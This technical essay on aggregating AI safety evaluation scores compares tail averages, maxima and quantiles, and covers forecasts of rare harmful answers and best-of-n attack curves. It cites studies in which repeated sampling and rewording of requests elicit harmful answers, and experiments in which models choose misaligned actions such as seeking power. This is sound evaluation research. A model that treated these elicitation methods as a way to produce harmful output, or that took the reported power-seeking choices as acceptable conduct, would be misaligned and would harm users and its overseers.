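The ranking of models is fairly stable. The study's rank correlations imply that changing the tail share from 5% to 10% or 2.5% swaps one pair of models. Leaving out Claude or Gemini as a judge swaps three pairs. In 44 of the 55 pairs, the difference in tail average is larger than the choice of prompts would explain.

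### One tail, two orders

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks slightly safer than Qwen3-235B on the log-risk scale, with a tail average of 3.868 against 3.895, but slightly more harmful on the probability scale, with 0.971 against 0.967. L is an increasing function of H, so both scales put the prompts in the same order and select the same worst 5%. The answers, the judges and the tail share are also the same, so the change of unit alone reverses the ranking of the two models.

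An example with two prompts in each tail shows how this happens. Suppose one model has H = 0.97 on both prompts, and another has 0.94 and 0.995. The first model has the higher average on the probability scale, 0.970 against 0.9675. But the log scale stretches the distance between 0.97 and 0.995, so the second model has the higher average log-risk, 4.06 against 3.51. Qwen's tail probably has a similar shape, with a few prompts scored very close to 1. A few extreme prompts would also explain why the interval for its tail average, 3.34 to 4.67, extends further upward than downward.

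The difference between Gemini and Qwen, the smallest of any pair, is not distinguishable from noise. Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times and found a 95% interval of −0.886 to 0.645 for the difference in log-risk. They give no interval for the probability scale, where the gap is only 0.004. So the reversal is not evidence that either model is more harmful. But more prompts would not remove the underlying problem, because the order of two tail averages could depend on the unit even if both were known exactly.

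The ordinary mean has the same weakness. Over all 901 prompts, DeepSeek-Chat has a lower mean log-risk than Mistral Large (1.296 against 1.322) but a higher mean on the probability scale (0.434 against 0.413).

The log scale also makes some rating steps count far more than others. The next table shows how the formulas transform a single severity rating, assuming that this rating alone determines one kind of harm and that the other three kinds are zero.

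| Rating | Probability scale | Log-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 13.82 |

On the probability scale, every step is 0.11. On the log scale, the step from 9 to 10 is about 17 times as large as the step from 8 to 9. The figure of 13.82 comes entirely from the constant 0.000001, which prevents taking the logarithm of zero. With a constant of 0.00001, a score of 1 would give 11.51, which would lower a tail average over 45 prompts by 0.05 for every such prompt. The gap between Gemini and Qwen is 0.027, so if Qwen had one more of these prompts than Gemini, the choice of constant would determine which model looked safer.

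Abhishek and colleagues prefer log-risk because most models are bunched between 0.96 and 1 on the probability scale. There is a case for this. If the scores are read as probabilities, going from 0.994 to 0.998 cuts the chance of a harmless answer from 6 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. But separating the models more clearly doesn't mean the scale measures how much worse one model is than another.

### Rules that survive relabelling

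In measurement theory, a scale is ordinal if its numbers express only an order (Marichal, 2009, *Aggregation functions for decision making*). A city that rates its air from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent) could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23. A statement about such numbers is meaningful only if its truth doesn't depend on which labelling the city uses. Abhishek and colleagues call H and L "ordinally meaningful" scores, and comparing tail averages is not meaningful on a purely ordinal scale.

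Suppose two models are each tested under four scenarios. One scores 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the other scores 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0. Each model's tail average at a 50% share is the average of its two highest scores.

| | Scores 0.9 and 0.1 | Scores 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average of the squares | 0.41 | 0.305 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Maximum of the squares | 0.81 | 0.36 |

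Squaring keeps every score in the same order, but it reverses the order of the averages. The maximum ranks the first model higher before and after squaring.

Relabelling can also change whether a single model crosses a threshold. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.70, below a threshold of 0.72. If we square the scores and the threshold, the average is 0.53 and the threshold is 0.518, so the model is now above it. The maximum is above the threshold on both scales.

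Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, report which rules avoid this problem. Take a rule that ignores the order in which the scenarios are listed and never falls when a score rises. If it also has to compare any two lists the same way after every relabelling that keeps the order of the scores, it must be an order statistic, up to a relabelling of its own output. An order statistic is the score at a fixed rank, such as the highest, the second-highest or the median. (A rule that gives every list the same value also qualifies, but it is useless.)

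The proof is short if the rule returns the common score when all the scores are equal. A list with aggregate c then ties with a list in which every score is c. Relabelling must preserve this tie, so the aggregate of the relabelled list is the new label of c. Suppose the aggregate of 0.20 and 0.80 were 0.50. A relabelling can leave 0.20 and 0.80 unchanged but move 0.50 to 0.60. The aggregate would then have to be both 0.50, because the list hasn't changed, and 0.60, because that is the new label of 0.50. The same contradiction arises whenever the aggregate isn't one of the scores in the list, so it must be one of them. Some relabelling turns any list of distinct scores into any other list of the same length, so the rule must pick the same rank every time. Monotonicity extends this to lists with ties.

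This argument assumes that a relabelling can move every score. On a scale from 0 to 1 that includes both ends, the ends stay fixed, so the argument does not exclude a few odd rules. One reports 1 if any score is exactly 1 and the median otherwise. Requiring the aggregate to change continuously with the scores excludes these rules.

So the maximum gives the same answer whether we relabel the scores before or after applying it, but the tail average doesn't, unless the tail share is so small that the two are the same. Quantiles also have this property. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, characterised them by this kind of invariance together with monotonicity and a continuity condition. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, needed only one condition. They showed that if a rule depends only on the distribution of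 scores, and relabelling before or after applying it gives the same answer for every continuous relabelling that never reverses two scores, then the rule is a quantile. Monotonicity follows from this. For bounded scores, the maximum is the 100% quantile.

*Quantiles and Medians* shows that the characterisation still holds when the only relabellings allowed are increasing and concave, meaning that they compress the top of the scale, as the step from log-risk to probability does. Restricting the relabellings in this way would therefore not help.

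These results weaken the argument that favoured the tail average in banking. The quantile fails subadditivity, but that axiom concerns sums, and adding two ordinal ratings is meaningless, so the failure doesn't count against using the quantile to combine them. The quantile still ignores how high the scores go beyond the cut-off, so an evaluator who has only ratings should prefer the maximum. If a single freak rating is a concern, the second-highest score is better than a tail average, because it limits the effect of that rating without assuming anything about the gaps between ratings. But the second-highest score would miss a real ability that appears under only one scenario, so the evaluator should first check whether the top rating is valid.

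### A separate scale for each scenario

Taking the maximum still means assuming that a 0.7 under one scenario indicates more capability than a 0.6 under another. This is reasonable if the tasks and scoring are the same in both. It may be false if different judges rate the answers from different scaffolds, or if one scenario uses multiple-choice questions and another uses open answers.

Suppose model A scores 0.7 with the first judge and 0.4 with the second, while model B scores 0.5 and 0.6. The maximum ranks A higher, 0.7 against 0.6. Stretching only the second judge's scale, so that 0.4 becomes 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.9, gives B the higher maximum, although each judge still ranks the models as before. Marichal and Mesiar report that if every scale may stretch independently, any rule that treats the scenarios alike must give all lists of scores the same value (again leaving aside special treatment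 of the end points). The remaining rules use the score from one scenario chosen in advance.

SHARP has this problem because each of its four kinds of harm has its own scoring formula. As a check on their main metric, Abhishek and colleagues took the highest of the four scores for each prompt and calculated a tail average of those scores. That calculation makes sense only if a 0.6 for bias is as bad as a 0.6 for unreliable information.

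Scores without a fixed unit can still be combined by ranking the models on each metric and treating the rankings as votes. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Arrow*, using results from MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice exams. On the logic exam, they ranked the models by accuracy, speed and length of answer. A majority of these rankings put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, a majority put Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and a majority put GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding one more model can then reverse the order of two others, which happened in 44 subjects. Gordienko and colleagues also identify patterns in the rankings that prevent these problems, but a ranking would still not show whether any model was dangerous.

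A simpler way to reach a danger verdict is to give each scale its own threshold and report whether the model crosses any of them. Stretching a scale moves its threshold along with its scores, so the verdict doesn't change. It is difficult to set thresholds that represent the same level of danger, but experts can do it by looking at example answers near each one. This is easier than justifying the size of every gap between scores on every scale.

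### Adding to a score and doubling it

Unlike an ordinal rating, a success rate on a fixed list of tasks has a fixed unit. With 50 tasks, a gap of 0.10 is always five tasks. But translation invariance and positive homogeneity carry over only partly from bank losses, because a success rate can't exceed 1 and a bank's loss has no such limit. A rate of 0.80 can't rise by 0.30, and a rate of 0.60 can't double.

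We could restrict the axioms to cases where the new scores stay between 0 and 1. Both the maximum and the tail average would pass, but the axioms would lose much of their purpose. A bank can offset a tail average of 90 by setting aside 90 in cash, but a developer whose model has a tail average of 0.65 has nothing comparable to set aside. Doubling is also ambiguous for a score. When a success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.80, the model solves twice as many tasks, but its odds rise sixfold and its log-risk, −log(1 − score), rises about threefold.

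The formula SHARP uses to combine the judges' scores, known in finance as the entropic risk measure, breaks positive homogeneity. In *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, Bellini and Liebrich (2026) classify rules by which relabellings of the scores give the same result whether applied before or after combining. For this formula, they find that only shifts do, meaning adding the same constant to every score. In the earlier example, scores of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.80 gave 0.60. If the judges used percentages and τ stayed at 0.2, scores of 20, 20 and 80 would give 79.8 instead of 60, which is almost the maximum rather than a compromise between the judges. Abhishek and colleagues avoid this by first putting every score on the same range, but their choice of 0.2 has meaning only on that range.

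Only invariance to a common change of units still applies to test scores. Such a change multiplies every score by the same positive number and then adds the same constant. Marichal calls a scale that allows only these changes an interval scale, with Celsius and Fahrenheit as the usual example. Bellini and Liebrich show that these are the only changes that give the same result whether applied before or after taking the mean, whereas for the maximum this holds for every continuous relabelling that keeps the order. It also holds for changes of units with the tail average, because the tail average is translation invariant and positively homogeneous.

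Correcting for guessing is a change of this kind. On questions with four options, a model that guesses scores 0.25 on average, so the usual correction is

corrected score = (raw score − 0.25) / 0.75

Suppose four scenarios give raw scores of 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.25, and the corrected scores are 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0. At a 50% share, the tail average is the mean of the two highest scores. The raw tail average is 0.775, and correcting it gives 0.70, the same as the tail average of the corrected scores. The evaluator can therefore correct the scores before or after combining them.

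This no longer works when scenarios need different corrections. A raw score of 0.70 on four-option questions corrects to 0.60, while a score of 0.65 on open questions needs almost no correction. The open scenario therefore shows greater ability despite its lower raw score. An evaluator should correct each score before taking the maximum or a tail average.

### Giving the scores a unit

Defenders of the tail average have a good reply to the ordinal-scale theorem, which is that an evaluator could convert each score into a quantity with a unit, such as a probability of harm, an expected loss or a length of task, before averaging. This conversion requires a model of how scores relate to harm, which other people may dispute.

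In the earlier example, one model scored 0.9 and 0.1, and the other scored 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose each score is the chance of completing any one task, and an attack involves five independent tasks. The attack might require all five, for example if they are steps in a sequence, or only one, for example if each is a separate way in.

| Quantity averaged | Scores 0.9 and 0.1 | Scores 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
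| Success rate on a single task | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Chance of completing all five tasks | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of completing at least one of five | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Each conversion gives a real probability, so each average has a clear meaning, but the averages differ on which model is more dangerous. Choosing a conversion requires facts about the attack that the scores don't contain. The maximum ranks the first model higher in all three rows. The maximum would still need a conversion if the threshold were a probability of harm, because someone would have to decide what probability a score of 0.9 represents.

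SHARP's two scales would also have clear, separate meanings if H were a calibrated probability. The average of H over the 45 worst prompts, multiplied by 45, would be the expected number of harmful answers, which is 43.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.5 for Qwen3-235B. The average log-risk would determine the chance that none of the 45 answers was harmful, assuming independence and ignoring the small constant. That chance would be practically zero for both models. Each scale would be legitimate for its own question, but the difference between the two models would not matter on either.

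Expected loss multiplies the probability of harm by the damage in money or lives. Damage can be added and doubled, so the finance axioms regain their original meaning. But an estimate of the damage from a successful attack may be far less certain than the test score, which makes the average less certain too. The average may also not exist. Bellini and Liebrich note that quantiles, unlike expected shortfall, are defined for losses so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite. For a catastrophe with no clear upper limit, the tail average could depend almost entirely on the maximum damage the analyst assumes.

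Task length depends less on guesses about attackers. METR's time horizon converts a model's results into the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Hours have a true zero and a fixed unit, but danger may not grow in proportion to hours. Suppose one model has horizons of 1 and 16 hours under its two strongest scaffolds, and another has 6 hours under both. The first has the higher average, 8.5 hours against 6. But if each doubling of the horizon matters equally, we should average the logarithms, which gives the first model a typical horizon of 4 hours and the second a higher one of 6.

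An evaluator who reports a converted tail average should therefore also publish the scores and the conversion formula. Readers who prefer another formula can then recalculate the average, as they can with padded scenario lists.

### When the unit doesn't matter

Many comparisons have the same result in every reasonable unit. In SHARP, the tail averages put 52 pairs of models in the same order on both scales and one pair in opposite orders. The other two pairs are tied to three decimals on the probability scale.

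An evaluator can check for this directly with first-order stochastic dominance, a standard condition that Mao and colleagues use. One distribution dominates another if its average is at least as high for every increasing function of the outcomes. When both models have the same number of equally weighted scenarios, the evaluator compares their highest scores, then their second-highest, and so on through the tail. If one model scores at least as high at every rank, its tail average is at least as high in any unit. For example, top scores of 0.9 and 0.6 beat 0.8 and 0.5 on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 don't beat 0.6 and 0.5 on every such scale, because the second model is ahead at the second rank.

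A weaker check is enough if everyone agrees that a given gain matters at least as much near the top of the scale as lower down. The evaluator then compares the models' tail averages at every share up to the chosen one. A model that is never behind has the higher tail average in every unit consistent with that assumption. The model with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 fails this check too, because it leads when only the top scenario counts but falls behind when both do.

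## Forecasts of rare harmful answers: a maximum that grows with the number of attempts

All the scores compared so far came from tested prompts and scenarios. A typical safety test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may process billions a day, some of which may produce worse results than the testers saw. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst case in a large deployment from a small test.

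The study concerns how often a model gives harmful answers, which depends on its tendency to refuse as well as on what it knows. The study is therefore related to dangerous-capability testing but is not an example of it. It is useful here because it shows how a maximum grows with the number of prompts.

### Extending the line beyond the test

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A test that samples one answer per query would almost always miss a behaviour with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, but repeated sampling can measure that probability.

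They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen level. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is tiny. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

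The forecast of worst-query risk has four steps.

1. Estimate p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and record what share of the test queries scored at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line through those ten points, log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back to a probability.

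The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which the line is approximately straight at the high end.

If the line continues to fit, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is one half in this invented example.

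| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably find none that elicits a harmful answer much more often than 1 time in 10,000, but a million queries would probably include one that does so about a third of the time.

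### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

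The new method's forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Most of the new method's forecasts (72%) were within a factor of ten of the true value, but a minority of very bad ones raised the average. Its forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

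In a smaller experiment closer to real use, researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful content. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

Another experiment varied the system prompt and measured how often a model chose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. The forecasts' average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But a developer most needs a forecast when testing has found no prompt that usually produces the misaligned action. In those cases the advantage was much smaller, with an average error of 0.14 against 0.18.

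No forecast covered a deployment more than 1,000 times as large as the test, so forecasts for billions of queries are untested. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, as they did in the experiments. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may break this assumption by adapting their queries to the model.

### A maximum needs its number of attempts

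A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of failing all of 30 independent attempts, so it has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, that chance rises above 99%. The model would score 5% on pass@1 and about 79% on pass@30, the measure in Anthropic's hacking results.

These figures depend on how success rates vary across tasks as well as on their average. If the model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average is still 5%, but it would solve only about 48% of the tasks with 30 attempts at each. To predict what repeated attempts can achieve, an evaluator needs a separate success rate for each task.

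Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026). They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any trick to get around the safeguards. The table compares one answer per request, produced by always taking the most likely next word, with 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, one answer | Answered at least once in 10,000 samples |
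|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at small sample sizes, but to more of them after 1,000 samples.

Some of these successes may be scoring errors, because another language model judged the answers. If it wrongly marked 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to succeed at least once in 10,000 samples. An evaluator who makes more attempts therefore needs more accurate scoring.

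The maximum over prompts depends on sample size in the same way. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a success rate of 0.90, the others have 0.02, and we measure these rates exactly. The next table shows the average result for random samples of different sizes.

| Prompts tested | Maximum | Tail average, 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

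The strong prompts make up a tenth of the top 1% however many prompts the evaluator draws, so the tail average settles at about 0.11. The maximum eventually settles too, at 0.90, but an evaluator who doesn't know how rare the strong prompts are can't tell when it has. The evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts here for a 95% chance of finding a strong one, and would need about 3 million if only one prompt in a million were strong. A maximum of 0.02 therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many prompts they tested.

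This stability is an advantage of the tail average when evaluators compare models tested on samples of different sizes. But 0.11 is not a good measure of danger, since an attacker who finds the strong prompt succeeds 90% of the time. The limit also depends on the distribution of prompts. If attackers wrote strong prompts ten times as often, the tail average would be 0.90.

### Measuring the tail directly

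Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to estimate rare probabilities. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model gives an answer with probability 0.20 and the original gives it with probability 0.0002, each occurrence counts as 0.001. The method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. However, it requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators often can't use it.

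With this method, Angell and colleagues measured the effect of rewording each request 25 times. For one request to Qwen, the estimated probability rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 under the most effective rewording. Then they used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, with the formula

chance that the highest of n risks exceeds t = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

where F(t) is the share of requests with a risk of t or less. The predictions were accurate, but the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. The random split could also put versions of the same request in both groups, which would make prediction easier.

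A forecast over a longer range can fail if the test misses a rare and more dangerous type of prompt, because a line through the common prompts can't predict that type's effect. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) applied the straight-line forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

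They solve this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a larger mock deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent simply to perform better reduced it about as much, by a factor of 15.

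An accurate forecast doesn't by itself make a model safer. In one version of the password experiment, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version avoided this by using only adjustments that would lower a risk score, and its highest leak probability fell sharply.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues avoid extrapolation in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) by searching the tail in stages. They define a distribution of prompts by using a separate language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into short strings of text. They then draw 1,000 prompts, keep the 10% with the most extreme answers, make small changes to those prompts to find more whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat.

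The behaviours they measured were very long and very repetitive answers, which waste computing resources but aren't dangerous capabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the answers exceeded 878 tokens. A tenth of those exceeded 1,719, and a tenth of those exceeded 8,118. About 33.5% of that last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries. Ordinary random sampling with the same number of queries would have produced only about one such answer. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting was 1.3%.

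In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average estimates agreed within the margin of error, but those checks didn't cover the rarest events. The prompts left after three rounds are roughly the top 0.1%, so the average length of their answers would estimate the tail average for that share. The method is therefore a practical way to estimate tail averages for shares too small for ordinary sampling, provided no length limit cuts the answers short.

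In some cases, the choice of prompt distribution mattered as much as the choice of model. When Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from a different vocabulary, the probability of a very long answer from NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. They present their figures as measurements under a stated distribution, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. A tail average for a dangerous capability would need to be described in the same way.

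### Scaffolds are not random draws

These methods carry over best to prompts, because a program can generate thousands of them from a fixed source. But the forecast applies only to prompts from that source, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the model and writes better ones.

Scaffolds and fine-tuned versions are a much worse fit. An evaluator may have three or ten of them, each built by hand after seeing what the earlier ones did. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to the ten highest values out of at least 100. An evaluator with only ten scaffolds would have to treat all ten as the tail. The evaluator would also have to explain what a forecast for the best of 1,000 scaffolds means when there is no population to draw the other 990 from.

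Like the maximum, the tail average may keep rising if the evaluator adds scaffolds as engineers improve them. It approaches a limit only if new scenarios keep coming from the same distribution, and a developer's next scaffold will probably be better than the last. Anthropic's experimental scaffold raised the best kernel speedup from 190-fold to 427-fold, and nobody could have calculated that increase from the standard scaffold's results.

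### A curve instead of a number

An evaluator can show how the maximum changes with the number of attempts. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for researchers who train many versions of a model with different settings and report the best. It plots the expected highest score against the number of versions tried. In one comparison of two text classifiers, a simple method was better for fewer than ten trials and a neural network was better for more, so a single maximum would have hidden the simple method's advantage.

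For the five scores used earlier (0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.80), the average maximum over all possible selections is as follows.

| Scenarios tried at random | Expected maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.80 |

This curve runs from the mean to the maximum, as the tail average does when its share shrinks. Each point is a weighted average of the ranked scores, with weights that never increase from the highest score to the lowest. For two scenarios out of five, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Every point therefore satisfies all five finance axioms. Each point also describes an attacker who tries a given number of scenarios at random and recognises the best result, which is easier to picture than a tail share of 40%.

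The original formula of Dodge and colleagues allows the same result to be picked twice, so its estimates are too low. It would give 0.56 instead of 0.59 for two scenarios and 0.70 instead of 0.80 for five. The table uses the unbiased estimator introduced in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020). Both formulas assume independent random trials, and Dodge and colleagues make no claim about results beyond the number of trials run.

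Because scaffolds don't meet that assumption, it is better to plot their scores against their cost. The earlier rule for an attacker with limited means took the highest score among scenarios that cost no more than a budget B. Repeating this for every B requires no probabilities and gives a curve that never falls. The curve shows the smallest budget at which the score reaches a danger threshold.

The token budget can greatly affect a model's score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the danger threshold were 8 hours, these models would cross it only with the larger budget.

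In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with the larger limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Few attackers would find that prohibitive, so a score from a much smaller budget is weak evidence of what even attackers with modest means could do. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. This trend could support a short extrapolation, but it can't continue indefinitely because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

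A larger token budget doesn't always raise a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found almost no gain from much larger budgets for one model on the Cybench hacking exercises. This suggests that more of the same effort won't help, but a different scaffold might still raise the score.

Two evaluators can also spend the same number of tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the long run succeeded 41.7% of the time, while at least one of the ten short runs succeeded 60.6% of the time. But on FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with the budget split. To show the highest result at each budget, an evaluator would have to try both methods and plot the better result. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, warns against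 putting a best-of-several score on the same axis as a single-attempt score, because the difference between them partly measures the extra computation. The comparison is fair only if the axis counts the tokens from every attempt, including the failures.

Money is a more general measure of effort than tokens because it can also cover fine-tuning and the time engineers spend on a scaffold. Any cost estimate will be rough. A scaffold that was expensive to develop may also cost nothing to copy once someone publishes it, and the evaluator should then move that scenario to its lower cost and redraw the curve.

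A decision still requires one point on the curve, so the evaluator can choose an attacker's budget before testing and compare the maximum at that budget with the threshold. If the tests stop short of that budget while the curve is still rising, the evaluator should report the last point as a lower bound on the model's score at that budget.
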